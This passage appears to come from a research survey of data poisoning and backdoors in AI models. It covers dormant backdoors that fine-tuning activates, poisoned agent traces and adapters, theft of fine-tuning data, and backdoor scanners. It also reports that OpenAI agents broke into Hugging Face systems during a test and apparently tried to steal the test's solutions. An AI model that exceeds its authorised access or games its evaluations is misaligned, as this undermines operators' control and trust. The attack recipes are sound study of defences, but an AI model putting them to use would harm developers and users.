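| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

The remaining effect in the largest model may be even smaller than it looks. After fine-tuning, it was 2.3 points at a poison rate of 0.001%, 3.3 at 0.01% and 2.6 at 0.1%. A real effect would normally grow when the poison rate increases a hundredfold, so some of it could be chance. Removing the labels that marked questions and answers makes the poison harder to filter out, but the effect in the largest model then disappeared (−0.3 points).

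### Why larger models kept one kind of poison and lost the other

Larger models kept more of the planted command but less of the planted preference. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues | Zhang, Rando and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.6 to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 604 million to 7 billion |
| Training text | 100 billion tokens at every size | About 40 tokens per parameter | 100 billion tokens at every size |
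| Payload | Harmful command after a trigger | Brand preference, no trigger | Four behaviours, three with a trigger |
| Post-training | Supervised, preference and reinforcement | Supervised only | Supervised and preference |
| Larger models | Kept more | Kept less | Leaked prompts more, otherwise no clear pattern |

The missing trigger may explain part of the difference, though it can't explain all of it. Fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, which is where the brand preference shows up, while a backdoor is active only when its trigger appears. But Zhang, Rando and colleagues also planted product preferences without a trigger, and those persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, even after preference training.

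Variety in the poison may matter more. Graf and colleagues used only 40 question-and-answer pairs per experiment. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, their largest model must have been trained on each pair many thousands of times. Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 50 pairs of products with 40 questions about each pair. Hu and colleagues used documents covering a wide range of topics and styles, and Slocum and colleagues found that diverse documents were a key reason why planted beliefs carried over to new situations. A model trained repeatedly on a few texts may memorise their wording without acquiring much of a belief, and a change of format during fine-tuning could then be enough to hide the effect. Larger models are better at memorising text, which might make the problem worse for the attacker. Nobody has tested this explanation.

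Some payloads also require skill. An agent has to recognise the cue in an unfamiliar request, recall the rule and write a working command, and small models may fail at any of these steps. The prompt-repeating attack, which also became stronger with model size, requires the model to reproduce a long passage correctly. Preferring one brand name to another takes almost no skill, so a larger model's greater skill gives it no advantage there.

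Neither the difference in scoring nor the amount of poison explains the opposite trends. Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works, which raises their figures, but their single-try success rates also rise steeply with model size. Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text at the same poison rate, so their largest model was trained on about 20 times as much poison as their smallest, yet it kept less of the poison's effect.

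Training length is harder to rule out as a partial explanation for the apparent effect of model size. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so the larger models were less thoroughly trained for their size. The smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest had 25. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to gibberish and language-switching poison depends on both model size and how far training has progressed.

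Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable as their own. Their evidence is a trend across three model sizes, with large differences between runs, and Graf and colleagues' results show that it does not hold for every payload. A direct test would plant the same command and the same preference in models of several sizes, keep the number of tokens per parameter constant and give all the models the same post-training.

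### Checking what an agent does

Because no developer can guarantee clean pretraining data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Their attack works only if the agent issues a particular kind of command, so a defender can look for that kind of command without knowing the trigger or finding any poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues propose several kinds of check but did not test how often any of them would stop the attack.

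The most robust checks don't require anyone to recognise the attack. A sandbox isolates an agent from the rest of the machine. If it also blocks connections to unknown servers, the planted command can't download its script. Giving the agent only the permissions it needs for its task limits the damage if a script does run. An allow-list is stricter and permits only approved commands or servers. All of these restrictions can also block legitimate work, since an agent that installs software needs to download and run things.

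Other checks depend on judgement, either from a person whom the software asks to confirm risky commands or from a separate classifier that screens them. These checks should work well when the planted command has nothing to do with the task, as with the rare trigger. They are weaker when a user has asked for a set-up script, because the planted command looks like the requested step with a different web address. A person who approves dozens of similar commands a day could easily miss it.

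Repeated attempts help both the attacker and the defender. If a check stops 99% of planted commands, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 100 independent attempts. But the first attempt has a 99% chance of being stopped, and the blocked command reveals the attacker's server to anyone who investigates. The defender can then block the server's address for every user and search old logs for it. This works only if the operator treats a blocked command as a possible sign of a backdoor and not as a random mistake. Investigation is also easier with the ordinary trigger, which produced the command in half of all tries, than with the rare one, where an investigator who repeats the request might see nothing unusual.

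Checks on commands do not help against payloads that involve no suspicious command. A backdoored chatbot that writes gibberish or recommends a certain product takes no action that a sandbox could block. Hu and colleagues are particularly concerned about coding agents that add subtle security flaws suited to each project. Such an agent is supposed to edit code, so somebody would have to review the code to find the flaw. They did not try to plant such a payload, and they leave open whether one would survive post-training as well as a fixed command did.

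## What an attacker must know about the victim's fine-tuning

An attacker who plants text on the web may succeed without knowing how the developer will post-train the model. An attacker who instead publishes a finished model for others to fine-tune runs the poisoned training themselves, so they can use as much poisoned data as they like without relying on crawlers to collect it or filters to miss it. But they don't control the victim's fine-tuning, which may erase the backdoor. They can try to build a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, or a dormant one that fine-tuning activates.

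### Surviving fine-tuning

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied whether backdoors survive the victim's fine-tuning in BERT, an early language model that people fine-tuned to classify texts. Their triggers were rare letter combinations. If the backdoor survived, a trigger would make the model label a negative film review as positive, a toxic post as harmless or a spam email as legitimate.

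Each step of fine-tuning lowers the model's loss on the victim's task. Its effect on the backdoor is approximately

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × (g_backdoor · g_task)

Here η is the learning rate, and each g is a gradient, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The step strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, which makes their product positive, and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. Kurita and colleagues therefore penalised conflict between the two gradients while training the poisoned model. To estimate the victim's gradient, they needed data from the victim's task or a similar one.

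One experiment compared an attacker who has the victim's dataset with one who has only a public dataset for a similar task. On film reviews, both attackers flipped 100% of the negative labels. On toxic posts, the rate was 100% with the victim's data and 96.7% or 100% with substitutes. The attack was less effective on spam, where the triggers flipped 57.8% of the labels with the victim's data. With a substitute they flipped 60.5%, but the model's score on ordinary emails fell from 99.0 to 68.8 out of 100, which a victim would notice.

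In the film-review test, the victim's fine-tuning settings mattered more than the data. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 cut the attacker's success from 100% to 65%, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the data. Using smaller batches as well lowered it to between 50% and 63%. The results did not improve when Kurita and colleagues planted the backdoor with the same learning rate and batch size, so aggressive fine-tuning seems to damage the backdoor even if the attacker knows the settings in advance. It also lowered a clean model's accuracy by two points.

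These results may not carry over to current models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested attacks under uniform conditions and found that some attacks that directly edit a model's parameters worked on earlier models but lost effectiveness on modern open models.

### Letting fine-tuning switch the backdoor on

To build a dormant backdoor, the attacker rehearses the victim's fine-tuning. They make a copy of the model, fine-tune it briefly on stand-in data and measure how well it produces the payload. Then they adjust the original so that the next fine-tuned copy will do better, and repeat this many times. They also keep the original's behaviour close to that of a clean model. The objective has two parts:

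minimise D(θ, θ_clean) + λ × P(FT(θ))

The attacker wants to publish a model that looks clean but produces the payload after fine-tuning. The published model has parameters θ, and D measures how far its behaviour differs from a clean model's. FT(θ) is the model after simulated fine-tuning, P measures how badly that model fails to produce the payload, and λ sets the balance between D and P.

Kurita and colleagues also wanted the payload to work after fine-tuning, but they did not require the trigger to fail beforehand, as it must in a dormant backdoor.

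FT, the attacker's rehearsal of the victim's fine-tuning, contains all of the attacker's guesses about the victim. The victim will use other data, train for longer and perhaps choose another method, so the attack works only to the extent that the rehearsal resembles what the victim does. Experiments on language models and image models differ greatly on how close the resemblance has to be.

### Language models

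In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) call their attack FAB, for finetuning-activated adversarial behaviours. They attacked Phi-2 and two Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They rehearsed the victim's fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Then they fine-tuned each poisoned model as a victim would, for 2,000 steps on one of four public datasets.

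The three payloads were mentioning a fast-food brand in answers, complying with harmful requests and refusing ordinary ones. The table shows how often each model did each of these before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on each kind of data.

| Payload and model | Before | General instructions | Code | Maths | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand mention, Llama 1B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
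| Brand mention, Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Harmful answers, Llama 1B | 14.2% | 51.5% | 82.8% | 93.0% | 73.6% |
| Harmful answers, Llama 3B | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Refusals, Llama 1B | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.2% | not tested |
| Refusals, Phi-2 | 4.6% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 21.7% | not tested |

The figures for harmful answers overstate what the attack added, because fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's safety training anyway. After fine-tuning on code, the clean 3-billion-parameter model complied with 42.7% of harmful requests and the poisoned one with 89.9%, so the attack roughly doubled the rate. The figures for brand mentions don't have this problem, since the clean models almost never mentioned the brand.

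The victim's fine-tuning task can also suppress the payload. Fine-tuning on general instructions teaches a model to answer ordinary questions normally, and the brand then hardly ever appeared. Fine-tuning on maths or medicine leaves those answers mostly unchanged, so a victim who tests only the model's maths may never notice the payload in its other answers.

The behaviour in these tests needs no trigger in the input, so any user may notice it after fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues also built a version with a trigger, which makes it a full backdoor. After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter Llama mentioned the brand in 40.1% to 68.1% of answers when the request contained a chosen keyword, and in at most 0.4% when it did not. Before fine-tuning, the keyword had no effect.

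To test how much the attack depends on the victim's settings, the team changed one setting at a time and repeated each run five times. The next table shows how often the smaller Llama model mentioned the brand, on average. LoRA trains a small adapter instead of the whole model. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and a warm-up gradually raises the learning rate at the start of training.

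| Victim's choice | Medical questions | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Linear schedule with warm-up | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate five times lower | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Learning rate twice as high | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Adafactor optimizer | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
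| SGD optimizer | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as strongly robust to these choices. Their results support that for longer training and different random seeds, but not for much else. Doubling the learning rate or switching to LoRA, a very common way to fine-tune, removed most of the effect. The clean model's rate is close to zero, so even a 4% rate comes from the attack. That might satisfy someone who wants free advertising, but not someone who wants a model to fail reliably.

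Other training methods gave intermediate results. The brand appeared in 12.0% of answers after preference training and in 6.7% to 17.0% after distillation, in which the model learns to match another model's predictions. Distillation results on maths varied widely between runs.

Knowing the victim's dataset did not help the attacker. The rate was 2.1% when the attacker rehearsed on the same medical questions that the victim later used, and 40.1% when the attacker rehearsed on Alpaca. Rehearsing on the victim's dataset also gave lower rates for code (0.5% against 12.1%) and maths (1.1% against 29.9%). Keeping a fine-tuning dataset secret therefore protects a victim less than one might expect, at least against this attack.

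Attacks on the smaller Llama model took an average of three and a half hours on one data-centre processor. Rehearsal multiplies the computation needed for training, so the team tested no models larger than 3 billion parameters. Nobody knows how well the method works on the much larger models that companies deploy.

The poisoned models also performed somewhat worse than clean ones. In the brand-mention tests, the Llama model's score on a set of science questions fell from 59.0% to 51.6%, and Phi-2's fell from 76.3% to 66.5%. A victim who compared them with the originals could notice the drop. To avoid that comparison, an attacker could offer a specialised model. The team trained a poisoned Llama model in Galician, which scored 48% on a Galician benchmark, compared with 42% for the standard model. Later fine-tuning on medical questions raised its rate of brand mentions to 92.3%.

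### Image models

In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text labels. Their trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, which makes the model give a wrong label of the attacker's choice. They rehearsed on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, then fine-tuned the model on five other collections, including ones of flowers, food and pets.

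Before fine-tuning, the trigger worked on less than 1% of pictures. Afterwards it worked on more than 99% in all five collections, and accuracy on clean pictures stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's. Fine-tuning weakened an older attack without any rehearsal, as it usually does. That attack's trigger worked on more than 90% of pictures before fine-tuning and on between 4% and 64% afterwards.

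The attack also worked under changes that nearly stopped FAB. Li, Wang and colleagues separately varied the model's size, the fine-tuning method, the optimizer, the learning rate and its schedule, and the length of training. The lowest success rate was 94.1%, when the victim trained only a set of added prompts. It was 95.7% with a tenfold increase in the learning rate and 96.5% when the victim fine-tuned every parameter.

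They attribute this to regularities in how gradient-based training changes a model, whatever the data. But FAB relies on the same kind of training, so this can't be the whole explanation. The payload is simpler than FAB's, since the model only has to choose a label, not write a fluent sentence about a brand. The attacker also shapes the trigger during the rehearsal. And the victim had only 16 pictures per category, so fine-tuning may not have changed the model much.

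The claim that the attacker needs no knowledge of the victim's task is a little too strong, because a trigger can push a picture only into a category that the task contains. In each test, the target was the first category in the dataset. An attacker who knew nothing about the task would have to guess at least one label, which is easy for common things such as dogs but hard for a company's own product codes.

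*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) considers victims who leave the model's parameters unchanged. In visual prompt learning, the victim trains only a border of pixels around every picture. The border adapts a model trained on ImageNet to a new task, such as sorting satellite images, and a fixed list maps the model's old labels to new ones. The backdoor works only when a picture has both a learned border and a trigger, here a small white square.

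The team tested three image models on everyday objects, house numbers and satellite images. With the ResNet50 model, the trigger worked on 96.9% to 99.2% of pictures, depending on the task. In a check without the border, a poisoned model gave the attacker's label for 0.1% of the triggered pictures, the same rate as a clean model. The whole attack on a smaller model took about 11.5 hours on one processor.

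Here the attacker does need to know the task. In the main tests, the attacker rehearsed on half of the victim's dataset. Rehearsing on a different collection of similar objects worked almost as well, with 97.6% success and no loss of accuracy. When the attacker rehearsed on photographs of faces and the victim wanted to classify everyday objects, the trigger still worked on 79.3% of pictures. But the model's accuracy was only 11.5%, barely better than guessing among the ten categories, so no victim would deploy it.

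Using a patch in one place instead of a border made little difference, giving 97.3%. The list of labels could matter more. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may work less well if the victim doesn't use the attacker's recommended list, but they argue that victims with little expertise would use it.

Training the poisoned model on the victim's kind of data also makes it more accurate on the victim's task. The poisoned ResNet50 reached 91.0% accuracy on everyday objects, while the clean one reached 51.6%. A victim who compared several models would probably choose the poisoned one.

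### What each attack assumes

The attacker always knows the base model, because they publish it. The other assumptions differ.

| | Kurita and colleagues | FAB | Dormant Backdoor | BadBone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | BERT | Llama 3.2 or Phi-2, up to 3 billion parameters | CLIP | ResNet or a similar image model |
| Task | Known | Unknown, but must not conflict with the payload | Unknown, except for one category | Known, including the list of labels |
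| Data | The victim's or similar | Any general dataset | A large public dataset | The victim's or similar |
| Fine-tuning method | Ordinary fine-tuning at a moderate learning rate | Full fine-tuning near common defaults | Almost any common method | Visual prompt learning only |
| Prompt format | None, since the model only classifies | Not varied in the tests | Learned prompts also work | Shape of the border can differ |
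| Cost of a wrong guess | Higher learning rate: success falls from 100% to 65% | LoRA: success falls from 43.6% to 8.8% on medical questions | Worst setting tested: 94.1% | Unrelated data: accuracy falls to 11.5% |

No test shows whether FAB would survive a change of prompt format. This gap matters most for language models, because chat formats differ between developers.

### How easy real recipes are to guess

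Many victims fine-tune in predictable ways. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models, also provides popular fine-tuning software, and Gloaguen and colleagues used settings close to its defaults for their victim. Someone who installs that software, picks a well-known public dataset and changes nothing is about the easiest target for an attacker.

But the defaults are only one of several recipes an ordinary user might reasonably use. Kurita and colleagues took their settings from the original BERT paper, with a learning rate of 0.00002. The standard victim in FAB trains the whole model with a learning rate of 0.00005, while the victim in Dormant Backdoor uses LoRA with a learning rate of 0.0002. The highest of these rates is ten times the lowest.

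When Gloaguen and colleagues prepared a clean Llama model for the FAB experiments, they used a learning rate of 0.00001, a warm-up and the Adafactor optimizer. In their robustness tests, that learning rate and that optimizer each kept brand mentions below 6%, and the matching schedule with a warm-up kept them below 18%. A victim who used the same settings would probably have escaped the attack.

An attacker does not have to guess how a victim will fine-tune a model if the victim follows a published recipe. For example, if a user were to repeat Olmo 3's published post-training on a tampered copy of the base model, the attacker could run the same training in advance. The largest commercial developers are poor targets because they pretrain their own models. Smaller companies, researchers and hobbyists are more likely victims, if a tampered model reaches them.

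An attacker who doesn't care which victim is affected can guess wrong about many victims' fine-tuning and still succeed. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that the threat is serious as long as a non-negligible share of fine-tuning runs activates the behaviour. That is reasonable if the attacker wants to insert advertising into a model that thousands of people fine-tune, but not if the target is one particular company, which may fine-tune the model only once, with settings the attacker never learns.

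### When the data carries the trait

An attacker can also supply the fine-tuning data and leave the choice of model to the victim. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences to remove any references to owls, then fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

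The teacher passed on its trait mainly when the student had the same base model. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. If both models start from identical parameters, a small enough training step on any teacher output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's and so passes on the trait. This explanation doesn't apply to a student that starts from different parameters.

Filtering the text can't catch this kind of poison because the text contains nothing suspicious, but the attacker has to know which model the victim will fine-tune. The indirect poisoning attack by Bouaziz and colleagues involves the same tradeoff. Finding out which model the victim will use is not always hard, since many companies build on a few popular open-weight models and name them publicly.

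*Phantom Transfer* (2026) suggests that this limit is looser than it first seemed. It adapts subliminal learning to ordinary instruction data and reports success across different models, including GPT-4.1. The answers in that data may carry traces of the trait that other models can pick up, whereas number sequences carry very little that they could use.

### How well scanners find dormant backdoors

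Kurita and colleagues proposed a simple scan for the backdoors they had planted. A tester adds each word in the vocabulary to sample texts and records how often the label flips. Rare words that flip many labels are suspicious. The triggers stood out clearly in the film-review and toxicity models, and less clearly in the spam model, where the attack was weaker. The scan would miss a trigger made of several words or one that doesn't yet flip labels.

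Scanners for image models had the same difficulty with dormant backdoors. Li, Wang and colleagues tested seven, which all caught two older attacks. Three caught a more recent attack, and none caught Dormant Backdoor, which the researchers say is because these tools look for a backdoor that is already active. The researchers report one pass or fail for each tool, with no separate result for the model after fine-tuning, so their test doesn't show whether scanning at that stage would work better.

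The BadBone experiments suggest that scanning a model after customising it may not be enough to detect a backdoor. Yang and colleagues state that they ran three detection tools on the adapted model, with the learned border in place. Neural Cleanse and ABS passed all six poisoned models, while MNTD gave a strong warning for both versions of the largest model and mostly missed the other four. Dormancy can't explain these failures, because the models had already been adapted. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* nevertheless attributes the scanners' poor results to dormancy, on the grounds that the user scans the model, gets a clean result and only then customises it.

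The paper also tested three methods meant to remove a backdoor without finding it. Further training on clean images left the attack's success rate at 99.1% in one model. Pruning suspicious parts of the network stopped the attack but cut accuracy on the victim's task from 77.5% to 52.1%. The third method left the backdoor in place and ruined the model.

For language models, a test that needs less computation has worked in at least one case. Many people compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits, which slightly changes all of them. When Gloaguen and colleagues compressed the poisoned Llama model to 4 bits, it mentioned the brand in 91.8% of its answers, although nobody had fine-tuned it. At 8 bits the rate was only 0.4%. Adding random noise to the parameters had a similar effect to 4-bit compression, with rates of up to 99.1%. Both seem to disturb the model enough to have the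 same effect as fine-tuning.

A defender could run this test before investing in a downloaded model, but the evidence comes from one payload in one small model. The tester also has to recognise the odd behaviour. A brand name in every answer is easy to notice, but in the version with a keyword, the tester would presumably see nothing without it. It is also unknown whether the test would work against an attacker who expected it.

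In 2026, Microsoft researchers described another approach in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a backdoor scanner for open-weight language models. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then checks which fragments cause unusual patterns in the model's internal attention and its output. It requires the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the payload, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The scanner looks for triggers that already have an effect, so it would probably find little in a FAB model before fine-tuning, and the main version of FAB has no trigger.

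According to Help Net Security, researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems, but scanners are so unreliable that this is weak evidence that nobody has tried something similar. Li, Liu and colleagues also found that defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stop attacks from another, which is a reason to test a model both when it arrives and after fine-tuning. The second test should cover more than the victim's own task. FAB's payloads appeared within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but a company that fine-tunes a model on medical questions and then checks only its medical answers could easily miss them.

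## Routes that avoid the open web: datasets, model files, contractors and insiders

At the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, an attacker needs about 190,000 crawled pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set. Someone who supplies a fine-tuning dataset can put 250 poisoned examples directly in it. The developer may check the dataset, but usually with fewer filters than it applies to web text.

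Poison also makes up a larger share of fine-tuning data than of web data. In Olmo 3's training, 250 poisoned items would be one in every 12.6 million web documents but one in every 9,200 supervised examples. The larger share is only a limited advantage, because in most fine-tuning experiments the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. The attacker benefits more from the smaller amount of clean training that follows, since that training can weaken or remove the backdoor.

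But these routes make the attacker easier to identify. A supplier has an account, a contract or an employer, and the developer probably keeps a copy of what the supplier provided.

### Three ways into an agent's training

Developers often train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested three places where an attacker could interfere: the traces, the websites and tools the developer uses to record them, and the base model.

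The second route turns a prompt injection into a backdoor. A developer can collect traces cheaply by having a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks, then train a smaller model on the record. An attacker can hide instructions in a page or tool that the teacher uses. If the teacher obeys them, its harmful action enters the training data, and the smaller model learns from it even if the instructions later disappear.

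The backdoor was designed to make the model leak a user's private information. The researchers tested it on customer-service tasks that require software tools and on web-browsing tasks, using models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters.

| Where the attacker interferes | Amount of poison | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 2% of traces | Over 80% |
| Recording environment, tool tasks | 5% of traces | 100% |
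| Recording environment, browsing tasks | 2.3% of traces | 91.7% |
| Base model, tool tasks | 50% of its earlier fine-tuning data, then clean fine-tuning | Above 90% |
| Base model, browsing tasks | 50% of its earlier fine-tuning data, then clean fine-tuning | Near 100% |

For the tool tasks, 5% of about 4,000 traces is around 200 poisoned traces, but Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 poisoned examples to teach an agent to steal credentials. Their payload may have been harder to teach, since their agent had to write out a command, while the agent in the tool tasks had to call one extra tool. The counts also aren't equivalent, because a trace contains several steps.

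The 50% poison rate is realistic for the base model because the attacker trains it. The backdoor then survived fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. Souly and colleagues removed their backdoor almost completely with 100,000 clean examples, so a victim with a much larger dataset might weaken the backdoor more than these results suggest.

The experiments provide less evidence about how an outsider would get into the recording environment. Boisvert and colleagues used simulated environments, so they did not measure how often a developer's agent would visit a stranger's page. To reach 2.3% of traces, an attacker would need to control a site that the agent visits often. A tool supplier is better placed because the agent may call the tool in every task. In the browsing tests, the trigger was text hidden in a web page, so the attacker would also need the finished agent to open a page they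 control.

The poisoned agents completed more tasks than the models they started from. On the tool tasks, the completion rate rose from 22.6% to 39.1% even when half of the added data was poisoned. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this improvement disguises the attack, but any useful training data would produce a gain. A fairer comparison is with an agent trained only on clean traces.

Most of the defences the researchers tried failed. Two safety classifiers flagged poisoned traces no more often than clean ones. A tool that monitors a model's parameters for unusual activity caught every attack, but also flagged 97% of harmless tool tasks and every harmless browsing task. GPT-5 mini, acting as a judge of the agent's actions, caught every attack in the browsing tasks with no false alarms, but in the tool tasks it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless actions. The researchers explain that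 a call to an outside service is not suspicious in itself, so a judge has to compare it with the user's request and the agent's earlier steps.

### Tampered adapters

Attackers can also hide a backdoor in a small adapter for an existing model instead of publishing a whole model. *The Philosopher’s Stone* (Dong, Xue and colleagues, presented at a security conference in 2025) assumes an attacker whose consumer graphics cards are powerful enough to train an adapter but not to fine-tune a full model.

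Researchers developed two attacks that use poisoned adapters. One uses a stronger language model to rewrite the poisoned examples so that they read naturally. The other merges a poisoned adapter with a good one that somebody else has published, so the attacker doesn't need a suitable dataset. In tests on models with up to 33 billion parameters, a tampered adapter made an agent download a stand-in for malware in up to 86% of attempts. With 100 poisoned examples, 1% of the data, a medical adapter recommended the attacker's chosen drug more than 92.5% of the time when the trigger appeared.

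The triggers could be phrases that users of such an adapter would type anyway, such as a request for effective drugs, so the attacker would not have to plant them. But people still have to download the adapter. Dong and colleagues treat popularity as a requirement of the attack, so they tried to preserve or improve the adapter's ordinary performance. They also tested three defences, none of which was fully effective: analysing the adapter's parameters, scanning for prompts that set it off, and training it further on good data.

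### Stealing the victim's fine-tuning data

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, showed that the publisher of an open-weight model can extract much of the private data a company later uses to fine-tune it, even if the company does the fine-tuning on its own machines. The publisher trains a backdoor into the model before release. After the company has fine-tuned the model and put it online, the publisher uses the backdoor's trigger to make it repeat questions from the private dataset.

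The team tested four base models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. Under realistic conditions, they recovered at most 76.3% of the questions in a 5,000-example dataset word for word, and up to 94.9% when they had some advance knowledge of how the questions began. The backdoor barely changed the models' scores on a general knowledge test.

In this attack, the victim's fine-tuning supplies the data the attacker wants, whereas fine-tuning usually risks erasing a backdoor. The attacker doesn't need to know the dataset in advance. Zhang and colleagues trace the leak to a default in some popular fine-tuning software, which trains the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. Training only on the answers should therefore remove much of the risk. An outside attacker must also be able to query the finished model, so a model that a company uses only internally would be harder to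 exploit.

Attackers can also steal data through the code that comes with a model. Standard software can't load every new design, so many publishers supply their own code with the parameters, and users have to run it. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the 60 most-liked large text-generation models on Hugging Face required this. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) covers about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing sites. According to Li and colleagues, it found that many developers misunderstood the setting that permits such code, believing it gave access only to descriptive information.

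In their own attack, malicious model code made a model memorise passwords and similar secrets while the victim fine-tuned it, even with no internet connection. The attacker could then retrieve the secrets by querying the deployed model. In tests on one model with 3 billion parameters, the team recovered more than 98% of the artificial secrets they had placed in three datasets. The preprint also claims success on a larger model and another model family, but it has placeholders where the figures should be.

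### Malware and backdoors on model hubs

Real attacks on model hubs have so far mostly been ordinary malware. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer identified a malicious imitation of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face. The uploaders had copied the real model's description and included a program that stole credentials from computers that ran it. Their version reached the top of the trending list with about 244,000 recorded downloads, but automated downloads can inflate such counts, so the number of victims is unknown.

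Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) advises victims to replace their credentials, check their antivirus settings and restore affected computers from a clean copy. Victims do not need to retrain a model, because the damage is to the computer. A timeline from Tech Jacks Solutions also lists two attacks that month involving pickle, an older file format that can run code when someone opens a model.

A behavioural backdoor consists of parameters, which a virus scanner can't tell apart from any other numbers. It does nothing when the file is opened and may take effect only after a company has built a product on the model. Li and colleagues' attack falls between the two categories because it starts as malicious code and ends as memorised behaviour.

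Dong and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face and, on its advice, searched a platform that collects vulnerability reports. They found no reports of backdoored adapters. This is some evidence that such attacks were rare or absent, but a model that misbehaves on one phrase is much harder to notice than a stolen password.

### Did the July 2026 intrusion change any models?

Breaking into the hub itself could be more serious than posting a fake model page, because an intruder could alter files that people already trust. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems during a test of their hacking abilities. They did not alter any existing public model or dataset, according to the public evidence.

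Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The company also checked its software packages and found them clean. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a detailed reconstruction, followed eleven days later. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test. They also uploaded their own datasets as tools for the break-in, which is different from poisoning someone else's.

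The agents' apparent goal fits this finding. Hugging Face believes they were trying to steal the test's solutions, and an employee who worked on the reconstruction told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Still, OpenAI reports that the agents found 14 exposed user credentials, confirmed that the accounts could change content on the platform, and downloaded four private code repositories. Someone with such a credential could replace a model in the owner's account, and the change might look like a routine update. As *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out, finding no unauthorised package does not mean that the intruder lacked the access to create one. Anyone who depends on a particular model can check it by comparing its files with a copy or checksum from before July.

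### Contractors and insiders

Very little is publicly known about how well AI labs check the people who write their fine-tuning data. Boisvert and colleagues name outside vendors and human annotators as sources of agent traces, but did not test any real vendor's controls.

The measured doses suggest that one person could write enough poisoned examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch languages from 50 to 90 examples, while the credential-stealing agent of Pallakonda and colleagues needed about 1,000. A contractor who wrote 20 examples a day, all of them poisoned, would need a week to write 90 and ten weeks to write 1,000. If the contractor poisoned only one in ten to avoid attention, the 1,000 would take about two years. Reviewers may also reject some of the examples, and the developer may split the work among several models. A contractor has much better odds than a web attacker of getting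 any one example into training, but may not be able to supply enough for a difficult payload.

An insider could change far more, including the training code, the data after it has passed every check, or the finished model's parameters. At least one case of sabotage is public. In October 2024, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said its commercial products were unaffected. The interference was disruptive, but nobody reported a backdoor.

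Outsiders can also gain some of an insider's access. Tech Jacks Solutions lists a May 2026 attack in which a compromised package from TanStack, an open-source software project, exposed what OpenAI called a "limited subset" of its source code. Being able to read code gives an attacker much less power than being able to change a training run, but the attacker could learn how the developer filters data or formats conversations.

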